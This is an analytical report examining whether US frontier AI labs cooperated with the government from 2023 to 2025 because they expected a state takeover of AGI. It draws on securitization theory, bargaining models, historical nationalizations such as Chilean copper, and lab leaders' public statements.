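# Did AI Labs Court Governments Because They Expected the State to Take Control of AGI?

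## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. In the United States, private companies, not the government, lead the effort to build it. People in the field call them frontier labs because they train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Between 2023 and 2025, the labs built close ties with the federal government, including its defense and intelligence agencies. One explanation is that their leaders expected the state to take control of AGI eventually and wanted to be in a good position before that happened.

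In 2023, OpenAI's usage policy ruled out military work, as did Meta's licence for its Llama models, and Google still had a public pledge not to build AI for weapons. About two years later, all three companies had dropped or loosened those limits, and the Pentagon had signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

A company that has told its staff and customers it will stay out of military work has something to lose by reversing itself, so the reversal needs explaining. Money, rivalry with China, competition between the labs or the change of president in January 2025 could each explain it without anyone having expected a state takeover. In this report, the "expectation motive" is the claim that such an expectation did matter. "Accommodation" is the cooperation this claim is meant to explain, in which a lab voluntarily shares information, gives early access to its models, does defense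 work or loosens its usage limits.

### Securitization, actual and expected

Lab leaders could have had the expectation motive only if they foresaw AGI becoming a security matter. Political scientists call the process by which an issue becomes a security matter securitization (the financial term is unrelated). Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, presents something as a threat to the survival of an object that people value, most often the state. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures that the normal rules of politics would not allow.

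On this view, the size of a danger does not settle whether it is a security matter. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on AI and national security, illustrates this with a coal plant near a border. Nobody expects the neighbouring country to bomb the plant if its smoke kills ten people there a year, but the country might bomb a launch site if a missile fired from it kills five.

Floyd explains in *Security and the Environment* that the Copenhagen School calls a claim that something is a threat a securitizing move, and considers the securitization complete only once the audience has accepted the claim. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, objects that the theory is vague about which audience matters and when it counts as persuaded. This vagueness is a problem for AI because the White House may act on a threat while Congress passes nothing. Floyd's own test, which is easier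 to apply, is that securitization exists when the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by the threat.

The United States only partly met that test in 2023. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They distinguished threat-based language, with a named adversary and urgent calls for exceptional measures, from risk-based language, with diffuse future harms and calls for precaution. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 was mostly risk-based, with "risk" and "regulation" as its most prominent codes, at about 42 and 20 percent. But the order also treated AI as a special case and named national security among the things at stake.

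RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the American and British government bodies that test AI models later shifted towards national security. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that by July 2026, releasing a powerful model in the United States could involve export-control threats, licensing requirements and talks with several agencies at once.

The dates matter because the expectation motive applies only if a lab foresaw securitization. By 2026, officials already treated AI as a security matter, so a lab needed no foresight to draw close to the government. In 2023 or early 2024, the same step would have depended much more on predicting securitization, which was not a safe prediction. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people with direct experience of commercial AI tend to resist abstract threat narratives, and that published research and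 open-source software strengthen this resistance. Systems that could plausibly confer a decisive military advantage would weaken the resistance, and talk of strategic competition with China had already made the audience more receptive to such narratives.

Lab leaders can be forecasters and securitizing actors at once. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, played both roles in a 2024 essay that forecast a government AGI project, because the forecast helps to bring about the dangerous world it claims only to describe. A chief executive is better placed to have that effect. Stritzel lists the speaker's authority among the conditions that help a securitizing move succeed, and few people speak about AI with more authority than those who build it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, argues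 that the more lab leaders describe advanced AI as close to a weapon, the stronger they make the case for state authority over releases and eventually over the labs.

In 2025 the government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds national-security framing throughout the major AI companies' replies. The companies did not all use this framing to ask for the same thing. Anthropic wanted stronger national-security frameworks, while Amazon tied national security to "technological dynamism and open markets."

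Floyd points out that the original theory studies who securitizes and with what effect, but not their intentions. She proposes looking at who benefits. The Clinton administration, for example, declared the environment a security issue but did not match the rhetoric with policy, and she concludes that the administration itself was the beneficiary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the security framing of AI a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation, so companies that want light rules do benefit from it. But Floyd's test has to be applied to them with care, because a lab leader could profit from the framing and still sincerely believe it.

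### Degrees of state control

"The state takes control" can mean anything from a reporting requirement to a seizure. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a range and argues that the real dispute is over narrower questions, such as who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release.

Reporting duties are the lightest form of state control. The 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, direct production for national defense and require companies to fill government orders first. The order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters with the government. The next president revoked it.

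Early access goes a little further. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel through which labs can let the government test a model before release. The channel may not be fully voluntary in practice, since the Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect such access. On paper, the company still decides what to do with its model.

Under soft nationalization, the state controls what a company builds, releases or sells, while the company stays in private hands. Researchers proposed the term in 2024 as an alternative to the popular picture of a new Manhattan Project. They expected Washington to adopt one measure after another as its security worries grew, and to turn to full ownership only as a last resort. Their list of measures also included contracts and routine monitoring, which drew the fair objection that most American industries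 face a good deal of regulation and nobody describes them as softly nationalized. The narrower definition used here excludes reporting and voluntary access.

State control, as the term is used here, includes priority orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which let the government make a company accept its contracts and fulfill them first. The Pentagon threatened to use the law against Anthropic in early 2026. Fortune speculated that doing so would have amounted to "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production pipeline. The passage is reproduced in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

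Control over releases interferes more with a lab's business. In 2026 the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and the restriction unjustified. The Cairo Review considers the technical merits less important than who had the authority to decide, which nobody had settled: a mix of cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials seems to have improvised the decision.

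Equity stakes are harder to classify. The Trump administration has taken a minority stake in the chipmaker Intel, which remains a private company. Such a stake looks closer to nationalization than a restriction on releasing a product does, but it may give the government less say over any particular product.

Nationalization proper begins when the state runs or owns a company, and it can do one without the other. In 2008 a federal agency took operating control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while private investors continued to hold shares in them. The following year the Treasury acquired about 60 percent of General Motors but left most business decisions to its managers.

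The state could also take control of AGI without taking over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a single project under direct government control that monopolizes the computing power needed to train frontier models. Private labs would keep their owners but could no longer do frontier work. For a lab's leaders, this might be about as bad as expropriation, without the compensation that the Constitution requires when the government takes private property.

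### Four premises

With these terms in place, the expectation motive comes down to four premises, all of which have to hold:

1. The leaders of the labs expected the state to take control of AGI.
2. They expected it soon enough to matter for decisions they made between 2023 and 2025.
3. They thought that early ties with the government would improve their position when it came.
4. This belief changed what the labs did, or when they did it.

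The significance of the first premise depends heavily on how much state control the labs expected. Any large company in a sensitive industry expects reporting duties, so the premise would be true but uninteresting if it meant only that. It becomes worth testing if the labs expected at least soft nationalization, and it is more striking the closer the expected outcome is to state ownership or a single government project.

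To have "expected" state control, a leader must have done more than consider the idea, but need not have thought it more likely than not. A leader who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the company might reasonably take easy precautions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. His preference shows that he had thought about state control, but his low estimate of its likelihood fits poorly with any confident expectation of a government project, at least by that date.

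The third premise can be false even if the first two are true. A lab leader convinced that the state would take control of AGI might avoid working with the government, believing that classified contracts and frequent briefings would only make the takeover happen sooner.

Most important, the first premise can be true and the fourth false. Suppose an executive sincerely believed in 2024 that the government would control AGI by 2030, and that year signed a lucrative defense contract that a competitor was about to take. If the executive would have signed the same contract in the same month without the belief, the belief doesn't explain the signing, however often it came up in interviews. The belief could also have had a weaker effect, if without it the lab would still have signed, but a year later. That would be enough to make the fourth premise true, which is why the premise includes timing.

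### What evidence can show about a motive

Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, holds that anyone who explains a decision by a belief must show that the decision-makers held the belief, that it shaped their choice, and that it did not simply reflect their material circumstances. For the labs, the first task covers the first three premises, and the second task is the fourth premise. The third task is easy to overlook, but if leaders came to see AGI as a state matter only because the state had become a promising customer, then money would explain why they courted governments.

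Public statements help mainly with the first task, and not reliably. Jacobs warns that what political actors say about their reasons is often systematically biased, because they gain by hiding self-interest and emphasizing the public good. Later interviews and memoirs have the same bias. Lab leaders have reason to stress the national interest to Congress, to present the state's involvement as inevitable to employees who dislike military work, and to assure investors that nobody is going to seize the company. Hardly anyone would say openly that a lab was cultivating officials because the state might one day take it over. The absence of such a statement is therefore weak evidence against the motive, and patriotic language is weak evidence for it.

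O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, disputes the common advice to trust private documents over public ones, and argues that private settings do not systematically favour the truth. A founder writing to a co-founder may also be trying to persuade. But an internal email from before a decision can show that a belief already existed, which an interview given two years afterwards cannot.

Timing and comparison bear more directly on the fourth premise, but there is an obstacle here too, because beliefs and interests tend to coincide. Jacobs gives the example of members of Congress. Those who vote conservatively on social issues are more likely both to hold conservative views and to represent conservative districts, so it is difficult to tell which produced the vote. Something similar may well happen at the labs. A company that wants defense customers hires people with national-security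 backgrounds, who bring the view that AGI is a security matter.

The informative cases are those in which a lab either expected a takeover or had an interest in courting the government, but not both. If a lab approached the government before there was money on offer or any pressure to respond to, that would support the expectation motive. If a lab whose leaders showed no sign of expecting a takeover made the same moves in the same months as the others, that would count heavily against it.

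Forecasts, legal powers and historical precedents can show that lab executives could reasonably have expected the state to take control of AGI. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, said in 2026 that people he considered serious had been talking about nationalization for several years, according to Futurism. But this does not show that any particular executive expected it when making a decision. The government's pressure on the labs in 2026 shows that a forecast of state control would have been at least partly right, but not that anyone acted on one.

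Even good evidence may leave several possible reasons for a decision. O'Mahoney gives the example of a state that invades its neighbour to demonstrate resolve, satisfy opinion at home and gain resources, and notes that it might not have acted without all three reasons. A defense contract could likewise have brought a lab revenue, standing in Washington and some protection against a takeover. There may then be no single real reason, so the useful question is whether the lab would have signed, and signed when it did, if its leaders had never expected the state to step in.

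## Why a firm that expects state control might cooperate early

Even a company that fears a government takeover might cooperate with the government early, to bargain over the terms of state involvement before officials settle them. State control comes in degrees. If the state does step in, officials will still have to decide who runs the research, what the owners receive and how much commercial business the company may keep. A lab that has already worked with those officials may get better terms than one that has fought them.

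### What each side holds

The labs' main asset is hard to seize. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard explains why, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab. Nobody has a settled recipe for a leading model, so much depends on the judgement of a few researchers, who have never written most of it down. They can also leave, since California lets them move freely between competitors and many of the most valuable ones are already so rich that another million dollars matters little to them. Rapid progress also helps the labs, because a model officials obtain today may fall behind the frontier within a quarter, and they will then want the next one.

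The government's assets are broader. It can offer subsidies, loan guarantees and contracts, or redirect chips, electricity and whole data centres. It can speed up some researchers' visas and delay others, and it can write permit rules, tariffs and export controls that suit one company better than another. Several of these measures would hurt an uncooperative lab by helping its rival. jhallard thinks regulation is much better at slowing a lab that resists than at improving one that complies.

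A lab can also refuse to work with the government, but the value of refusing depends on whether another company will agree. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program to bring machine learning into military operations, after its staff protested. According to *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, the defense start-up Anduril then began work on the project, plausibly in Google's place.

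Leung also offers a general account of how each side's position changes over time. She studied American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, which all have great economic value and affect national security, and treated each as a contest between the state, firms and researchers. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's dangers, while firms want profit and researchers want to do research. At first the state pays for work that nobody can yet sell. Once there are products, private funding takes over and firms become the main innovators, so the state needs them more. But the state's power to legislate also becomes more useful, since it now has particular products and companies to regulate. Leung therefore expects the state and firms both to depend on each other more and to clash more, mainly over sales abroad and military uses that upset the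 public.

In 2019 she predicted that Washington would increasingly constrain AI companies for security reasons, especially through export controls, and that AI researchers would lose influence over their employers. She also expected the industry to split into firms that refused defense work and firms that accepted it, with the second group made up mostly of less prominent companies. This last forecast held up less well, since by 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four of the most prominent labs.

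Leung's account poses a problem for the idea that firms cooperate because they expect state control. In her account, firms seek profit and treat the military as another market. She predicted much of the accommodation years in advance without assuming that any executive feared a takeover. She allowed that AI might be an exception if AI firms became unprecedentedly powerful, or if tension with China let the state direct them far more successfully than she predicted.

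### The obsolescing bargain

A lab has more reason to bargain early if it expects its position to get worse. The best-known theory of how this happens is the obsolescing bargain, which the economist Raymond Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarizes it. A multinational company that wants to open a mine can choose between countries and has skills the host country lacks, so the government offers it good terms. The company cannot move the mine once it is built. Local firms learn the business, and the profits that go abroad start to look excessive. The government can now raise taxes, add conditions or take the mine.

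A data centre is about as hard to move as a mine, and labs have signed commitments for computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. Applied to AI, Vernon's theory predicts that labs will seek lasting terms from the government while it still needs their help and before they sink much more money.

Later research gives firms less reason to cooperate early. Eden and colleagues report that in most case studies the companies kept their bargaining power. Andersson notes that nationalizations of multinationals' subsidiaries largely stopped in the mid-1970s, although the theory implies that host countries should have become ever more able to carry them out. The most relevant evidence comes from Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), which examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Kobrin found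 that bargaining power mattered, but that manufacturers did not lose it steadily, as mining and oil companies did. He concluded that in industries where technology keeps changing, the bargain goes out of date very slowly and the company may even grow stronger. Frontier AI is much more like these industries than like copper mining.

The labs may be giving up this protection, however. Their leverage comes largely from researchers who can quit, and jhallard observes that every frontier lab is trying to automate as much of its research as possible. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people may fall apart under government pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research looks more like a defense contractor, and the government has decades of experience in managing those. Officials might therefore only have to wait until the research is automated. An executive who expected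 AGI soon would have reason to expect this too, and so to seek terms while the lab still needed its researchers.

Vernon was writing about foreign companies. American labs are in some ways more vulnerable, because they have no other government to defend them against Washington and would find it hard to move. But they can sue in American courts for the compensation the Constitution guarantees.

### An illustrative calculation

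How likely would a takeover have to be before cooperation made sense? The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that private control of a lab is worth 100 to its owners. If the state takes over, a trusted partner keeps 60 and a holdout keeps 20. Cooperating early costs 5, whether or not a takeover follows, because of staff who resign, customers who object and engineers who could have worked on something else. If *p* is the chance of a takeover, the expected values are:

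- Cooperating: 100(1 − *p*) + 60*p* − 5 = 95 − 40*p*
- Holding out: 100(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 100 − 80*p*

At a 30 percent chance of takeover, the expected value is 83 points for cooperating and 76 for holding out. The two are equal at 12.5 percent, and cooperating is better at any higher chance. The threshold is low because cooperating takes only 5 points from the firm and adds 40 if a takeover happens.

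So far the chance of a takeover has not depended on what the lab does, but cooperation might raise it, for example by teaching officials how a lab works. The holdout in the example still faces a 30 percent chance and still expects 76. The cooperating lab expects 95 minus 40 times its own chance of a takeover, so cooperation is the better choice as long as that chance stays below 47.5 percent.

If a lab starts with a lower estimate, cooperation can raise the chance of a takeover by much less before holding out becomes the better choice. At 15 percent, holding out is worth 88, so cooperating is better only if it raises the chance to no more than 17.5 percent. Executives who already consider a takeover likely therefore have less reason to worry about hastening it.

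The gap between 60 and 20 is the most speculative part of the example. Even under state control, a company can keep a good deal, as AT&T did when it kept running its telephone network after the government took control in 1918. The cost of 5 matters more for judging motives. If defense work makes money and upsets nobody, cooperation has no net cost, and a lab should take the work even if it sees no chance of a takeover.

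### Several labs at once

A lab also has to consider what its competitors will do. Suppose two labs have the same payoffs as before, and the chance of a takeover is 20 percent if neither cooperates, 25 percent if one does and 30 percent if both do.

| | Lab B holds out | Lab B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds out | A gets 84, B gets 84 | A gets 80, B gets 85 |
| Lab A cooperates | A gets 85, B gets 80 | A gets 83, B gets 83 |

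Each lab does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. So both cooperate and get 83, although each would get 84 if both held out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a private understanding between the labs would not solve it, because each would gain by breaking it.

The result depends on how much each lab's cooperation raises the chance of a takeover. If each cooperating lab added ten percentage points instead of five, a lab that expected its rival to hold out would get 84 by holding out and 83 by cooperating. But if the rival had already cooperated, the lab would get 79 by cooperating and 76 by holding out. One lab's cooperation, or even a rumour of it, could then be enough to make the others cooperate.

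The government may also want fewer partners than there are labs. jhallard imagines it choosing one lab to champion, probably a willing one somewhat behind the frontier, and giving it resources. In another of the essay's scenarios, several labs compete to be the most "workable" partner and adjust their safety norms towards what the current administration wants to hear. Either prospect would increase the reward for cooperating before other labs do.

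Competition makes it more plausible that a lab cooperates because it expects state control, but also makes that motive harder to detect. A lab that approaches the Pentagon a month after its rival may fear being the only holdout in a government takeover, or it may just not want to lose the business.

### Cooperating to prevent a takeover

A lab might also cooperate in the hope that the state will then see no need to take over. Economists have studied a similar strategy in environmental policy. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which people who want a stricter law must bear the cost of political action to get it. If companies voluntarily make some of the improvements, the rest may not be worth that cost, and the companies avoid the stricter law. The paper also uses growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was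 becoming more likely, and finds that companies responded by releasing less of their toxic chemicals.

Experiments have since tested the other half of the argument, that voluntary measures reduce the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* studied how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

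This suggests that AI labs would make voluntary commitments jointly, before legislation, and only as demanding as needed to relieve the pressure. In the example, if cooperation lowered the chance of a takeover from 30 to 20 percent, it would be worth 87 instead of 83. Even if a later government treated partners no better than holdouts, cooperation could still be worthwhile, as long as it lowered the chance of a takeover to below about 24 percent.

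But the theory fits ordinary regulation better than it fits a takeover. Someone who joins a conservation group wants less pollution, and a company can supply that while keeping its factory. Officials who want a military advantage from AGI may want the capability itself, which a lab's promise to be careful does not give them. To pre-empt a takeover, a lab would probably have to provide much of what the government hoped to gain from one, such as early access to models, priority for government work and strong protection against foreign spies. The executive branch can also already issue orders under the Defense Production Act, so it may find it easier to act than scattered citizens do.

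Safety pledges are weak evidence that a lab cooperated because it expected state control, since a lab that only wanted to avoid reporting rules or a licensing law would make them too. Offers of access and priority are closer to what a lab would do if it were worried about losing control to the state.

### Whether a later government would keep its side

The main objection to this argument is that the officials who welcome a lab's help may have left office by the time the state takes control. An administration in 2024 cannot promise how a different one will treat the lab in 2030.

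Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when war is costly and some settlement should leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that they may fail to settle because at least one side would later have an incentive to break the agreement. Powell (2006) likewise argues that the problem arises when a side has an incentive to renege and cannot rule out doing so in advance. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. A lab can take the American government to court, but the government can change the law, and jhallard assumes it will if the stakes are high enough.

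The objection reduces the value of cooperation but does not necessarily eliminate it. Suppose that a later government may ignore the lab's record and leave it with the same 20 points as a holdout. At a 30 percent chance of takeover, partner status is worth 12 points if the lab can rely on it completely, and the lab gives up 5 points to get it. Cooperation is therefore still worthwhile if the status has more than a 42 percent chance of surviving. The revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI is some reason to doubt that the chance is that high.

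Two American copper companies in Chile faced this problem and made different choices. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) recounts that Kennecott sold the Chilean state 51 percent of its El Teniente subsidiary in 1967 and stayed on as manager of the mine. Anaconda chose not to sell its large mines then, and did not agree to sell 51 percent of two of them until 1969. Kennecott seems to have had something close to the expectation motive. The head of its Chilean operations recalled having thought since the mid-1950s that nationalization was only a question of time, according to *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (ronsimpson, 2011), a blog post and so a weaker source. The government's negotiators were surprised when the company offered them a majority stake.

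Salvador Allende became president in 1970 and nationalized the mines the following year. Edwards explains that the government did so by constitutional amendment because an amendment automatically annulled the existing contracts, including the assurances the companies had received in the 1960s. It set compensation at book value minus each year's profits above 12 percent of book value since 1955. The government applied this formula to Kennecott, despite its earlier cooperation, as well as to Anaconda, and calculated that the companies were due nothing and owed Chile about $400 million.

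Kennecott did get some money, though, because it had not relied on Chilean goodwill. It had lent the joint venture that ran the mine the $80 million from the sale. According to ronsimpson, the company insured that sum with the US government and had the Chilean state guarantee it under New York law. It also arranged for banks in Europe and Japan to have a stake in the mine's future sales. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, calculates that Kennecott left with at least $93 million in compensation, on top of about $115 million in profits since 1964. Its Chilean investment had a net worth of $69 million at the start of that period.

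Eden and colleagues cite Moran's work as evidence that Kennecott received nearly full compensation and Anaconda none, whereas Edwards lists both as uncompensated. They appear to be counting different things. Kennecott recovered the proceeds of the sale with interest, but it was still claiming about $178 million for its remaining shares. Kennecott had also failed to anticipate the political change that mattered most. Moran notes that people in Santiago had commonly expected the next president to be another Christian Democrat or a conservative, who might yield to a little foreign pressure.

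A company can cooperate early without trusting a future government if it secures terms that such a government would find hard to undo. Kennecott bought insurance from the US government against the Chilean government, but an American lab cannot buy insurance from the US government against that same government. Its closest substitutes are protections in statute, long contracts with cancellation costs, and systems that agencies would struggle to replace. It can also seek immediate benefits, such as revenue or help with permits, although these would be attractive even if it expected no takeover.

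A commitment problem gives labs another reason to cooperate. Fearon argues that such problems cause preventive wars, since a declining power may attack because its rising neighbour cannot credibly promise restraint once it is stronger. Officials could come to see a lab close to AGI in a similar way. Its leaders might promise to respect the government's authority, but nothing would hold them to it. If the lab had already let government staff inspect its models and work alongside its researchers, defiance would be harder and the promise easier to believe. On this reasoning, openness gives the government less reason to take control early.

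### What to look for

If the expectation motive influenced the labs between 2023 and 2025, the bargaining argument makes several predictions about how they should have behaved.

1. The labs cooperate before anyone compels them. A company that waits for an order has little claim to be a trusted partner, and its compliance afterwards reveals nothing about what it expected.

2. They try to shape rules as well as make sales. A lab that cares about the terms of state control should have views on who tests models, who may possess them and what role private companies would play in a government AGI project. Ordinary lobbying for lighter regulation does not count for much here, because companies in every industry do it.

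3. They accept work that loses money. In the example, the lab pays 5 for better treatment later. A company that sought only revenue would not do this, unless it thought that a cheap pilot would lead to a large contract. To separate the two, one would want to know whether the lab expected the work to pay for itself eventually.

4. They cooperate more as AGI seems nearer. The net gain from cooperation in the example is −1 at a 10 percent chance of takeover, 7 at 30 percent and 15 at 50 percent. Unfortunately for this test, better models also attract more military customers. A lab that changed its forecast before it had anything new to sell would be more informative.

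5. They seek protection that would outlast the current administration. A lab worried about a takeover several years away should want allies in both parties and terms written into law. One that drops its old contacts after an election and courts only the winners is more likely to be after contracts or favours in the near term.

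## What lab leaders said in public about AGI and state power

Lab leaders have talked about AGI and governments for more than a decade, and they have often conflated three claims: that AGI will give great power to the nations that have it, that the state should be involved as a regulator, customer or partner, and that the state will take control. An executive can believe that AGI will settle the rivalry with China and that Washington should inspect the labs, and still expect to keep running a private company. Only the third claim is direct evidence that labs courted governments because they expected the state to take control of AGI, and lab leaders have rarely made it.

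### Altman before ChatGPT

Sam Altman wrote two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and did not mention governments. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wanted the United States and every other country to regulate the technology, and thought the US government would need a new agency because it had lost the tech industry's trust. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Beyond a certain point, the rules might require developers to use computers with no network connection and to have a person approve each round of self-improvement.

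These are proposals for state involvement, but in two asides Altman came closer to predicting state control. He said that governments, once they got serious, were "likely to out-resource any private company". He also noted that there was precedent for classifying privately developed knowledge that could cost lives on a large scale, citing SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. A government could overtake the labs by outspending them, or control their research by classifying it, without taking ownership of the companies.

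Altman did not say what either possibility would mean for AI companies, and he expected American companies to have some part in the first superhuman system. But he raised both possibilities when he had no lab to protect or government contract to win, so these remarks are harder to attribute to self-interest than almost anything he said later. Among the people he thanked for reading drafts, he singled out Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. So the future heads of two frontier labs had probably both seen these ideas by 2015.

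Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed Altman in June 2021, and the transcript appears in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. By then OpenAI had set up a capped-profit company and taken a billion dollars from Microsoft, and Klein asked whether the public sector should have paid instead. Altman replied that OpenAI had first tried to get public funding but found no interest. He said this would be a public project if the country worked better. He also thought that no company, "certainly not ours", should control such an important technology.

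OpenAI had therefore approached the government for money years before 2023. Altman described a public project as something that ought to have happened. He did not suggest that it was still coming, although he could easily have done so in answer to Klein's question. When Klein brought up competition with China, Altman raised the possibility of "huge public sector pressure" and said that OpenAI would probably not have much influence over it. If he believed that, he had less reason to court officials than the bargaining argument assumes.

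### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders had a large business to consider when they wrote about governments after the release of ChatGPT. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, said that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size and called for independent audits before new systems were released. It also warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cause grievous harm. OpenAI thus claimed that AI would give nations power, but its call for government insight amounted to little more than a duty for labs to report what they were doing.

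In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the leading developers should coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect advanced systems and restrict their deployment.

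A lab that joined a government project would no longer control its own frontier research, so here the heads of a lab were openly discussing an outcome close to state control. But they offered it as one option among many and did not say how likely it was. They had in mind a project run by several governments to build something more advanced than AGI, which is very different from the US government taking over OpenAI.

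The proposal also placed no burden on the company at the time, because the founders wanted to exempt models below a high threshold from licences and audits. A blogger at Jabberwocking called the plan "pie in the sky", reckoning that superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away. The founders thought it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years, so they may have taken the prospect more seriously than the blogger did.

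OpenAI also had expert advice on how states deal with technology companies. It thanked Jade Leung, whose thesis had forecast tighter constraints on AI companies but not a state takeover. Her involvement is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI expected regulation than that it expected to lose control to the state.

In March 2024, Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected the road to AGI to be "a giant power struggle". That struggle could be between companies, countries or factions inside a lab, so the remark doesn't show that he expected the state to take control. OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated him four months earlier.

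Altman's next major statement, a July 2024 essay in the *Washington Post*, was much more about states. He wrote that who would control AI was the urgent question of the time, and that the world faced a strategic choice between a democratic and an authoritarian version of the technology (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world (quoted in OODA Loop, 2024). He also told Axios that the democratic world needed to win (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

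Altman wanted the government as a partner. Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* quotes him calling for joint work on security and for public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, which would give American companies more computing power. He also asked for a clear commercial diplomacy policy for AI. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detects an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman's essay mentions coercion of AI companies only by authoritarian governments. He warned that such governments would force American companies to hand over user data if they took the lead, but he did not raise the possibility that Washington might also coerce companies.

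Altman's private pitch to Donald Trump was similar. In a 25-minute call shortly before the inauguration in January 2025, he told Trump that the tech industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to the Japan Times, which cites three people familiar with the call. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had agreed on a $100 billion deal to build data centres. If Altman meant the forecast, he expected AGI by January 2029, soon enough for a takeover to matter to decisions he was making at the time. But he presented AGI as something private companies would deliver for the president. He may have done so because he feared a takeover and wanted to persuade Trump that none was necessary, or only because he wanted Trump's backing for his data centres.

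Two months later, in its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned the White House that people's freedoms were threatened both by powers that would take them away and by "layers of laws and bureaucracy". In 2023 the company had proposed an international authority that could restrict the deployment of the most powerful systems. That proposal exempted weaker models, so the comments were not strictly a reversal, but the new emphasis suited an administration that disliked regulation.

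Altman's best-known comments on nationalization date from 28 February 2026, when he answered questions on X about OpenAI's new contract for classified military work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that many of the questions touched on whether the state should take over AI development. Altman said in this session that AGI might be better as a government project, a preference he had already expressed in the 2021 interview.

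Still, the occasion helps explain why Altman voiced it. Many employees had signed a letter backing Anthropic, which had refused similar terms, and some users were calling for a boycott of ChatGPT. Altman said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they have more power than the government. That is a respectable democratic principle, but it was also convenient for him because he was defending a military contract. He added that he would also be terrified of a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance.

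Altman came nearer to giving a motive when he said that good relations between the government and the labs would be "critical over the next couple of years", but he did not say what would happen without them. Kahn explains that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing a lab or forcing it to hand over its technology, but this is Kahn's account of the stakes, not Altman's. The journalist Casey Newton suggested on the *Hard Fork* podcast that Altman did not want nationalization, at least for now, and hoped an agreement would take pressure off the whole industry. Newton is essentially suggesting that Altman courted the government because he expected it might take control, but this is an outsider's inference about a contract signed in 2026.

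Wilkins wrote in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Altman expected the threat of nationalization in the long term, but the quotations in the article do not support this. Altman said he had thought about the possibility, didn't know, and considered it unlikely on the current trajectory. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he also denied that the government had threatened OpenAI to get the deal, but called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

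### Amodei and Anthropic

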